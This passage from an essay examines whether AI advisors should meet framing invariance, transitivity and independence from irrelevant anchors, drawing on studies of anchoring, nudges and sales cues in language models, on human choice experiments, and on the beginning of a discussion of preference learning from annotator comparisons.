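The website would have assigned the same reference number regardless of the car's value, so that number carries no information about the value, whereas the valuation guide's figure does, because the guide would have printed a lower one for a worse car. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the numbers alone, so an advisor has to judge where each number came from to satisfy the requirement.

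Her budget limits which car she can buy, but it doesn't affect what a car is worth. An advisor that raises its valuation because she has more to spend has made an anchoring error, while one that recommends a car for 9,000, more than she can afford, has made the opposite error by ignoring her budget. A filter that deleted irrelevant numbers before the model read the message would therefore have to determine which question each number was for.

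To decide whether two descriptions state the same problem, an advisor often needs to know what the user cares about. Whether a number is relevant is usually a more factual question, because it depends on how the number came about. But the advisor often has only the user's or the seller's word for that.

### How far a number should pull an answer

Researchers measure the pull of an anchor by asking the same question with a high anchor and a low one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a logarithmic version of the standard anchoring index:

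index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor).

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7. If a model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the index is ln(110/95) / ln(150/66.7), or 0.147 / 0.810, which is about 0.18. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Because the index uses logarithms, an answer that is double the true value counts as much as one that is half of it. The median answers in the 1974 wheel of fortune study give an index of about 0.31.

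The index should be 0 for a random number, but not for every number. Suppose the advisor's own estimate has a typical error of s, the source's figure has a typical error of t, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. The best combined estimate then gives the source's figure a weight of

s² / (s² + t²),

and this weight is what the index should be. If the source is as accurate as the advisor, the index should be 0.5. If its typical error is twice as large, the index should be 0.2. An advisor that already knows the answer has an s of zero and should not move at all, however good the source.

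An advisor can have an index of 0 even if the anchors changed its answer. For example, it might answer 100 without an anchor but 130 after both the high anchor and the low one. A test of the requirement therefore also needs an answer given without an anchor.

### One number from two sources

Jhang tested whether models distinguish noise from evidence by giving them the same numbers but attributing them to different sources. For each of 50 factual questions, the anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one version, Jhang told the models that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and first asked whether the true figure was higher or lower. In the other, Jhang told them it came from a reliable reference source. The last column below gives the share of answers, when no anchor was given, that showed the model already knew the fact. These figures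 come from a trial run with ten other questions.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, reliable source | Answer already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

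GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the requirement almost exactly. Random numbers had no detectable effect on their answers, and the 95 percent intervals (−0.15 to 0.09 and −0.07 to 0.10) rule out an effect as strong as the wheel's. The small Qwen3-8B's answers seem to have shifted nearly as much as the random numbers did, but its interval runs from −0.20 to 2.24, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The figures for gpt-oss-120b are nearly as imprecise.

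The index can easily produce intervals this wide. If a model gives one answer in thousands instead of units, the index changes by about 8.5 for that question and by 0.17 for the average over 50 questions. Models that lack the relevant knowledge probably make more errors of this size.

The test is therefore precise mainly for models that could already answer most of the questions, and a random number should have little effect on those answers. This weakens the result, especially for Gemini with high reasoning, whose answers barely changed whether the numbers were random or came from a supposedly reliable source. The problem is smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because their answers weren't fixed and did change when the same numbers came from the supposedly reliable source.

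They may even have moved too much. If GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80 percent of the answers, ignored the source on those questions and copied it on the rest, its index would be 0.2. Its actual index was 0.43, which suggests that it sometimes gave up a correct answer for one that was wrong by a factor of 1.5. This estimate is rough because the 80 percent comes from only ten questions. A seller can call any number reliable, so an advisor that defers to that label is only partly protected against anchors.

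### Studies that still find anchoring

Earlier studies disagree. Jhang, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models and reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in the stronger GPT models they tested, even when the models were told to ignore the number. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo put the wheel of fortune question and variations on it to six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. Higher anchors mostly raised the estimates, but by very different amounts.

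Stronger models also appear to anchor when they negotiate. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain against copies of themselves over the price of an object. In each of 100 games, the seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, the buyer's valuation was between 60 and 80, and the seller made the first offer. The team rescaled prices so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's valuation. The rank correlation between opening offers and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and final prices were often close to the opening offer.

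An opening offer is relevant because the buyer can learn something from it about what the seller hopes to get, and it usually sets the upper limit of the bargaining. These correlations are therefore not evidence of a failure to ignore irrelevant numbers. Some of the correlation may also come from the rescaling. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the parties always settle at 48. With a cost of 20 and a valuation of 60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a valuation of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.20. The rescaled prices rise and fall together from game to game, although the opening offer never changes. This is a realistic worry because the models often opened at 50, whatever the object had cost them.

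To isolate anchoring, researchers could vary the opening offer at random while keeping the cost and valuation fixed. They could also ask the buyer's advisor for both a counteroffer and the most the buyer should be willing to pay. The seller's opening offer may properly affect the counteroffer, but it should affect the maximum only if it reveals something about the object's quality or its price elsewhere.

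*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested anchors that really were irrelevant. Each of 100 factual questions followed a sentence giving a number from a slot machine, and the model chose from nine answers, including the correct one and both anchors. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. For the version of Qwen2.5 7B tuned to follow instructions, the low anchor moved the average answer down by 14 percent of the range of options, and the high anchor moved it up by 20 percent. The total pull was about 0.34, close to the wheel's effect on people. For the equivalent version of Llama 3.1 8B, it was only about 0.09.

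They then traced the effect inside the network. They ran the control prompt, kept the signals in a selected set of connections, and replaced all the others with signals from the slot machine prompt. To find which connections mattered, they measured how far the model still favoured the correct answer over the anchor. A small share of the connections accounted for most of the effect, and high and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers.

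Suppressing those connections in an advisor might make it ignore relevant numbers, such as a dosage limit or a budget, as well as irrelevant ones. That would happen if the same connections carry both kinds, which the experiment didn't test because all its anchors came from a slot machine.

Several differences could explain why Owusu and colleagues found that random numbers clearly shifted models' answers, while Jhang found no such effect in the leading models. Owusu and colleagues tested small models from 2024. Their anchor was also one of the nine answer options, so a model that favoured any option it had just read would look anchored, whereas Jhang's models had to write their own number. Confidence probably matters as well. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if they were wrong, and moved toward them when unsure,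 even if their answers were accurate.

The best current models can therefore ignore a number that the prompt identifies as random, at least when they know most of the answers. Advisors usually face harder conditions. A model can't have memorized what Maria should offer for her car or how long her kitchen renovation will take, and Maria won't label the misleading numbers in her messages. There is much less evidence about how models behave under these conditions.

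### Defaults and decoys

A preselected option can influence a choice much as an anchor influences an estimate. So can a decoy, an option that a seller adds to make another look better. A decoy works only on someone who violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neither is a number, so an advisor influenced by them doesn't break the requirement about anchors. But it makes a similar mistake if it lets the choice depend on something that has no bearing on which option is best.

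Whether a default is relevant depends on who set it and why. A pension fund may preselect the plan that suits most members, while an airline may preselect the insurance that earns it the most. Jhang compared the effects of defaults and real advice by asking models to estimate the probability that one of two options was better for the person described. The test covered 32 everyday decisions, such as those about software settings, subscriptions and insurance add-ons. When the prompt explained that the default had been set at random, switching it from one option to the other changed GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate by 0 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 1. Switching the recommendation of an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances changed their estimates by 50 and 53 points, respectively.

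Agents that choose for themselves do worse. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave models tables of options and found that defaults, suggestions and highlighting swayed the models much more than they sway people. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, changed their behaviour but did not eliminate the problem. For some models, though, nudges designed to help people choose well also improved the results. An advisor that disregarded every default and highlight would lose that benefit.

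Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in a simulated online grocery. They ran 3,600 agents built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each agent bought one product from each of six categories. Some agents saw a preselected product, some saw a cue about what other people chose, and a control group saw neither. Both nudges changed what the agents bought. Turning on extensive reasoning weakened the effect of preselection, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller ones.

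Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence and does not make agents more robust. The change could still be partly an improvement. An agent that reasons well should give more weight to other shoppers' choices, which are some evidence of quality, than to a ticked box in a shop, which usually is not. It should also check whether the claim about other shoppers is true, but an agent that sees only the shop's own page often can't.

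As for decoys, Halimeh and colleagues report that Bösch showed in 2025 that they work on agents of this kind too.

### The price of a sales cue

How often a cue changes a choice is a poor guide to what it costs the user. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured that cost directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sales message to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call that price increase the message's price-equivalent. The full study ran 113,472 trials with seven models.

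These results are for headphones in three of the models, all of which almost always chose the cheaper of two identical products when the prices differed by 10 percent.

| Message | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
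| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it, against 1 in 10 returns the other | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with 10,000 customers every time. It kept choosing them until they cost 12.9 percent more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The messages also influenced Claude Sonnet, despite its low figures. It tended to choose the product with the expert recommendation when prices were equal, but switched for a small saving.

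The last row of the table is the clearest failure, because both products have the same return rate and only the wording differs. The other rows are harder to judge, because a sensible shopper might pay a little more for headphones that 100,000 people really did buy. GPT-4o also distinguished between relevant and irrelevant experts. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth about 2 percent, while one from suitable experts was worth about 22 percent. But GPT-4o had no way to check whether such claims were true.

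List position also affected the models' choices. Being listed first had the same effect as a price advantage of at most 3.2 percent for the price-sensitive models, 14 percent for GPT-4o mini, and over 80 percent for two small models that hardly responded to price.

Errors like these matter more in an advisor that many people use. When individual shoppers overreact to different cues, some of their mistakes cancel out across the market, but an advisor can make the same mistake for all its users. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites evidence from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) that AI shoppers can concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can substantially change which ones.

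### When the user's own number came from an anchor

An anchor can distort what the user tells the advisor about herself, as well as the advisor's answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with digits above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more, depending on the product, than those with digits below it.

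Yet each student's prices were consistent with one another. Almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number seems to have set the general level of a student's prices, while the differences between products reflected real preferences. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis adapted the experiment and found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods, so the original percentages may be much too high for most purchases. People are probably most vulnerable to anchoring when they have little idea what something usually costs.

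Suppose Maria tells her advisor that a keyboard is worth at most 55 euros to her. A number in an advert led her to that figure, and a different advert would have led her to say 30. The advisor itself has not been given an irrelevant number to ignore, because what a user says she would pay is normally the best evidence of what she would pay. Maria may never have had a price in mind before she read the advert, so there may be no anchor-free answer to compare hers with.

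Questioning her further may not reveal the problem. If the first number set the level for all her later answers, she will still rank the products sensibly and be less willing to buy as prices rise. She could pass every test of transitivity, and the advisor would have no reason to doubt the 55 euros.

The advisor could accept her figure, which respects what she said but lets the advert influence what she pays. It could use the market price instead, but that doesn't measure what the keyboard is worth to her and might act as another anchor. It may be better not to ask for a price. Since the students' rankings held up much better than their prices, the advisor could ask whether she would rather have the keyboard or something else she could buy with the same money. This won't always work, because a keyboard and a dinner out are harder to compare than two bottles of wine.

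The advisor often doesn't need an exact value. If she would have said anything from 30 to 55 euros depending on the advert, a keyboard that costs 20 is worth buying and one that costs 80 is not, whichever advert she saw. The advice depends on the anchor only if the price is between 30 and 55. In that case the advisor can tell her that her preferences don't determine whether she should buy it, as it could with the user who had no exact rate for trading pay against free time. The advisor should also avoid introducing an anchor itself, for example by opening with the question of whether she would pay 80 euros.

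If Maria has a budget of only 55 euros, the advisor has to respect that limit. But if 55 euros is her valuation, a system that tries to work out what she would have wanted without the advert assumes she had a definite value before she read it, when she may have had only a range.

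## Whether consistency makes advice better

Most people break at least one of the three requirements and get by anyway, so anyone who wants to hold advisors to a higher standard has to explain what users would gain. People may accept the requirements once they think about them, or fairness may demand the same advice for users with the same facts. An inconsistent advisor may also be easier for sellers to steer, harder to trust and less accurate.

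### Do people accept the rules on reflection?

The statistician Leonard Savage once made a choice that broke an axiom of his own theory. He reversed it when he noticed, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If users are like Savage, an advisor that follows the axioms recommends what they would have chosen after more thought.

Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974 with the same axiom, which is closely related to the independence axiom. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices between gambles, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common response. In later experiments that met modern standards, people also often kept their original choices, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

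Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to a different conclusion. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to make a later choice for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and the experimenters showed them each case where their choices broke a rule they had selected. Participants could then drop the rule, change their choices or leave the conflict alone.

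On average, about 85 percent of people selected each of the six sensible rules, and about 11 percent selected each rule's opposite. People broke the rules they had selected slightly more often than the ones they hadn't. When people saw a conflict between their choices and a rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

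Transitivity is the only one of the six rules that is also one of the three requirements for advisors. Of the participants, 83 percent selected it, and they corrected 27 of their 41 violations and dropped the rule in only two cases. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's detailed results, 32 of the 41 violations came from one task, in which people chose between the same gamble and sure amounts that rose from $14 to $16.50. Someone who takes $15 over the gamble but then takes the gamble over $15.50 has probably been careless. The other nine violations were cycles among three gambles, and participants corrected five of them.

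Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people see violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The new experiment tested only the second of these two, so the transitivity result seems to depend on the original 41 cases.

Herweg and colleagues changed the procedure and got nearly the opposite result. They left out the absurd opposite rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They also let all 237 participants, including those who had never wanted the rule, revise their choices. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the rule, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not wanting it.

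| Rule | Selected at first | Broken at least once | Intentional share of clear cases | Intentional share among people who had selected the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take a lottery with worse chances throughout | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Treat lotteries with the same prizes and chances alike | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Ignore a prize that both lotteries share | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

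Across all four rules, Herweg and colleagues classed about 70 percent of the clear cases as intentional. That is probably too high. In most of these cases the person rejected the rule at the start and never changed her mind, and she may have rejected it because she wanted to choose for herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people generally dislike having choices made for them. An AI advisor leaves the decision to the user, so someone who didn't want a rule to determine her choices might still want the advice to follow it.

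Some people have a reason to break transitivity, such as a dislike of regret. Suppose a user is comparing three savings products whose payments, in euros, depend on which of three equally likely interest rate outcomes occurs.

| | Rates fall | Rates hold | Rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 200 |

She most wants to avoid finding out that she missed 200 euros. If she picks B over A, she will miss 200 euros when rates rise, but if she picks A over B, she will never miss more than 100. She therefore prefers A to B, and for the same reason she prefers B to C and C to A. An advisor that respected her dislike of regret in each pair would have her switch from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B. If it showed her all three products together, she would see that each is equally likely to leave her 0, 100 or 200 euros short of the best,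 so she has no reason to prefer one.

There is less evidence about the other two requirements. Herweg and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) in which people compared their choices between simple lotteries with their choices between equivalent two-stage ones. On average, people revised their choices to make them match. This supports framing invariance, but the earlier results on the disease problem were mixed. None of these experiments tested anchors.

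The main objection to this argument is that people's acceptance of a rule depends on how researchers present it, which resembles a framing effect. An advisor can partly avoid this problem by showing the user the conflict and letting her decide. Many people seem to want this. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 46 percent were willing to give up a dollar to reconsider choices that involved at least one of the rules. But offering to point out conflicts is a weaker standard than requiring that the advice never contain any.

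### The same advice for the same facts

Ben, who has the same tumour and wishes as Ana, has a different complaint. If the advisor recommends surgery to her and radiation to him because they write differently, it treats him unfairly, even if he has never thought about rationality.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue against consistency as a general standard of rationality, but they make an exception for cases like this, using the example of DNA evidence in court. In a 2003 study by Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students read realistic files from rape cases. Some saw the accuracy of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a match if the defendant was not the source. Others saw natural frequencies, such as how many of every 100,000 people who were not the source would match anyway. When the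 files used conditional probabilities, 45 percent of the professionals and 55 percent of the students voted to convict. When they used natural frequencies, 32 percent of the professionals and 33 percent of the students did. A verdict could therefore depend on how an expert witness chose to express the numbers.

A court can require every expert to use the same format, but an advisor can't require this of its users, so it has to rewrite their questions or learn to ignore differences in format.

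Equal treatment doesn't guarantee good treatment. Only 13 percent of the professionals could work out the probability that the defendant was the source when given conditional probabilities, compared with 68 percent when given frequencies. If every court used conditional probabilities, defendants would face the same standard, but most of the people judging them would misread the evidence. The argument therefore supports requiring framing invariance in addition to accuracy, but not in place of it.

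Giving two people different advice is also not always unfair. If two users can't rank the same pair of jobs, an advisor can toss a coin for each of them without wronging either. But advice that changes with wording could be unfair, because wording may depend on a person's schooling, first language or local hospital, and the same groups could then get the worse advice every time.

### Steering by wording

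A company that sells through an AI advisor has an interest in finding wording that sways it. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o would pay more for headphones just because the message gave the share of buyers who kept them instead of the share who returned them. A seller who knows this could get a higher price by changing the message, without improving the headphones or lying about them.

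Such sentences are also easy to find. Andrews recommends testing models on large numbers of invented choice problems, because models can answer far more questions than human subjects can. Sellers can use the same method to search for effective sentences, as they could for cycles, and a sentence that works on a popular advisor will affect the advice given to a large share of their customers.

One objection is that sellers can also exploit a consistent advisor, because it is predictable. If an advisor always ranks printers by price, manufacturers will sell cheap printers and expensive ink. But to do that they have to change the product, and the developer can respond by adding the cost of ink to the comparison. If the advisor responds to wording, manufacturers can raise its ranking of a printer without changing the printer or its price. Framing invariance doesn't prevent manufacturers from making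 false claims, but people can check those.

The argument applies only when a particular wording moves the answer in a particular direction. An advisor whose answers vary at random also breaks framing invariance whenever two wordings happen to get different answers, but a seller can't use that variation.

### Trust and predictable values

Ajayi and colleagues argue that to trust an autonomous agent, human or AI, people have to be confident that its values are reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range that a pluralistic society can accept. Coherent values fit together, so seeing the agent's choice in one situation helps an observer predict its choice in a similar one. If an agent's choices had no pattern, nobody could rely on its next one, even if it had chosen acceptably every time someone checked. Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test was meant to check for such a pattern.

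The step from predictability to transitivity is weak, because choices can be predictable without being transitive. Tversky's employer, who hires by IQ and experience, has circular preferences, but anyone who knows his rule can predict every choice he makes. Arkes and colleagues make a similar point about Sen's polite guest, whose choices look inconsistent even though he consistently follows one simple strategy of taking an apple only if it isn't the last one.

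However, users usually don't know the advisor's rule, so they draw conclusions from the few recommendations they see. If an advisor has told Carla that tariff A is better for her than B, and B better than C, she will assume that A is better than C and may never ask. Fish can make this kind of inference too. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which male fish watched pairs of rivals fight and worked out the relative rank of rivals they had never seen fight each other. Carla's inference is safe only if the advisor's preferences are transitive.

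A tester who asks an advisor a thousand questions before release wants to predict how it will answer millions of others, with wordings and nearby numbers that the test didn't include. If either can change the advice, good test results are a less reliable guide to the advice users will get.

Ajayi and colleagues' argument is about agents that act for themselves. A user who makes her own decision doesn't need to trust an advisor as much, because she can ask for its reasons, compare them with what she knows and ignore the recommendation. But being able to do this protects her only if she can judge the reasons, and people often ask for advice because they can't judge them on their own.

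### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

If an advisor gives two different answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong. Suppose it puts a startup's chance of success at 60 percent when the question is worded one way and 50 percent when it is worded another. Whatever the true probability is, at least one answer is off by 5 percentage points or more. Matching answers don't show that the advisor is right, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

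In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether consistency can be used to measure accuracy when nobody knows the right answers yet. They built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them for the probabilities of events that had happened after the models' training. They then applied ten logical checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 and whether a paraphrased question gets the same answer.

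More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

Some checks are uninformative because a forecaster can pass them by always answering "50 percent". Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten, including the ones for opposites and paraphrases. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of one event times the chance of a second event given the first to equal the chance of both. Its first two answers multiply to 25 percent, but it gives 50 percent as the chance of both. Paleka and colleagues excluded from their analysis forecasters that did worse than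 this one.

Researchers tried to improve a forecaster with a program that asked it related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent with one another. The forecaster then did better on the consistency checks that the program had targeted, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

This is less surprising once one works out how much accuracy there is to gain. Let x and y be two answers to the same question, m their average, and t the outcome (1 or 0). Then

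((x − t)² + (y − t)²) / 2 = (m − t)² + ((x − y) / 2)².

Replacing both answers with their average therefore reduces the squared error by the square of half the gap. For the startup, that is 0.05², or 0.0025, while always answering "50 percent" gives a squared error of 0.25. Removing a ten-point gap, which looks bad in a consistency test, hardly changes the accuracy of the forecasts, because both answers share most of the error.

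The high correlations probably reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Training for accuracy also seems to make models somewhat more consistent. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts and found that it broke fewer of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although they hadn't trained it to follow them. There is some evidence that training for consistency can improve accuracy too. According to Andrews, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) made a model better at predicting what consumers buy by training it on artificial choices that fit a utility function. But real consumers' choices often come close to fitting one, so consistency was part of what the model had to predict.

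Forcing rankings to be consistent can make them worse. Suppose the best order of tariffs for Carla is A, B, C, and the advisor correctly prefers A to B and B to C but wrongly prefers C to A. A developer who removes this cycle by reversing one comparison at random has one chance in three of fixing the mistake. Otherwise the advisor ends up with two wrong comparisons instead of one.

People with consistent beliefs may be no more accurate than others. *Does Consistency Predict Accuracy of Beliefs?* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2010) reports a survey of people at an economics conference about a screening test for prostate cancer. Respondents with contradictory beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while those whose beliefs obeyed the laws of probability were substantially less accurate. Arkes and colleagues, describing a later version of the study, report zero correlation between consistency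 and accuracy, and add that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is a single survey on one subject, but it is a reason not to judge an advisor by consistency alone.

### Consistent and wrong

An advisor that answers "no" whenever someone asks whether to do something is perfectly consistent. Its answer doesn't change with the wording of the question or with irrelevant numbers, and it never recommends A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

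Arkes and colleagues give a more serious example. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 percent chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. Another person, who is 99.9 percent sure that it does and gives a 1 percent chance that it doesn't, is far closer to the truth but has incoherent beliefs, because the two probabilities add up to 100.9 percent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first person's and delayed treatment. By one estimate, the delay led to about 330,000 deaths.

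Advisors could also become consistent in a way that suits their developers. Daniel Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia, explained the benefits and harms of prostate screening to a patient, who decided against it and later died of prostate cancer. The family sued, and a court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Arkes and colleagues report that he then began to recommend the test to all his male patients, although he didn't think the evidence supported it. This made his advice more consistent but worse. A developer worried about lawsuits could similarly make its advisor tell everyone to get every test, and the advisor would still pass any consistency check.

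Arkes and colleagues also question whether inconsistency costs people much. They searched the literature for each of the main rules.

| Rule | What they searched | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 107 articles | No case of anyone becoming a money pump |
| Same preference whether choosing or pricing | 1,036 articles | Four studies tested for a cost, and people mostly learned to avoid it |
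| Framing invariance | Several hundred articles | Indirect signs in a few negotiation experiments |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 200 publications | None |

The four studies in the second row looked at people who choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A trader can sell such a person the rejected lottery at the high price she put on it, swap it for the one she prefers, and buy that one back at the low price she put on it. In one experiment, a third of participants reversed their preferences in this way at first. That share halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 percent after nine.

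Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one deserved a closer look. They warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that inconsistency is harmless, since many researchers assume the harm and never measure it. Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two concurrent gambles provides at least one fairly clear case of harm.

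These findings are less reassuring about advisors than about people. People stopped reversing their preferences because they lost money and noticed. An advisor loses nothing when Carla pays 3 euros for the tariff she already had, and unless someone reports the loss to its developer, the advisor will make the same mistake with the next user. The searches also covered individual people, who are less attractive targets than a popular advisor.

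They also object that a person can't check every belief against every other. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have 4,498,500 pairs to check. This is a good excuse for people but a weaker one for developers, who can test millions of pairs automatically, though not every question a user might ask.

Rules that decide by the most important difference and ignore the rest can produce cycles, but according to Arkes and colleagues, they often predict better than a weighted sum of every factor when there is little data to set the weights. For example, Tversky's employer might hire better people with his rule than with a formula estimated from a dozen past employees. This is a reason not to insist on transitivity when it would require a worse method, although an advisor with a lot of data will seldom face that choice.

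It can also be hard to tell whether advice is wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision biased only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best answer from the information given. She would need to know what might happen, how likely it is, what she can do and how the researchers will score the result. If an experiment asks people whether to take an umbrella but doesn't say how bad it is to get wet or to carry one for nothing, people will make different assumptions, and researchers can't tell from their answers who reasoned badly. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with help from AI. Of the 39 that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to support the claim.

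Many questions to advisors have the same problem, including the one from the user considering an investment in a friend's startup. The main practical advantage of consistency tests is that they need no answer key, so a tester can still see that the advisor says "no" to one wording and "uncertain" to another. But the advisor may have judged the risk the same way both times and assumed a smaller profit in one of them. It would then help her more by asking how much she could gain than by giving the same answer twice.

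### Which requirements the arguments support

The five arguments support the three requirements to very different degrees.

| Argument | Framing invariance | Transitivity | Independence from irrelevant anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance on reflection | Mixed evidence | Some evidence, from few cases | Not tested in these experiments |
| Equal treatment | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Steering by sellers | Strong | Only if the seller controls the comparisons | Strong |
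| Trust | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Accuracy | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

Ignoring irrelevant anchors is the consistency standard most clearly justified by accuracy. A random number contains no information about what Maria's car is worth, so a valuation that moves towards it can improve only by luck. The wording of a question sometimes does contain information, so an advisor trained to ignore all differences in wording could lose some accuracy. Accuracy can't justify either standard when there is no correct answer, as when a user's values don't rank two jobs.

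Equal treatment is a weak reason to require transitivity, because an advisor with a stable cycle can still treat everyone equally. It can tell everyone who asks that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A seller can exploit the cycle only by choosing which options the advisor compares, for example by having it compare a new tariff only with the customer's current one.

The case for transitivity therefore depends more on the money pump and on the inferences that users draw from earlier advice. A simpler reason to want transitivity is that without it, an advisor may have no best option to recommend. Suppose an advisor prefers surgery to radiation, radiation to a drug trial, and the drug trial to surgery. If Ana asks which of the three she should have, it has to name one or decline to answer. Whichever treatment it names, it would have told her that one of the others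 was better if she had asked it to compare only those two.

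## Learning preferences from choices that conflict

An AI advisor that prefers surgery to radiation, radiation to a drug trial, and the drug trial to surgery may have learned this cycle from people. Developers train language models partly by paying annotators to choose the better of two answers to the same question. These choices can conflict, so developers need a method for turning them into a single standard.

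Suppose one of the questions is which electricity tariff Carla should take. Annotators compare three answers, recommending tariffs A, B and C, and see each pair equally often. They choose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent of the time, and C over A 60 percent of the time. From these choices, the standard training method produces an advisor that favours A, while a newer method produces one that recommends C two-thirds of the time.

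### From comparisons to scores

The standard method begins with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry model connects these scores to people's choices by assuming that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by supposing that an annotator's impression of each answer is its score plus a random error, and that the annotator picks the answer with the better impression. Adding the same number to every score leaves these chances the same, so one score can be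 set to zero.

Developers fit the scores in four steps:

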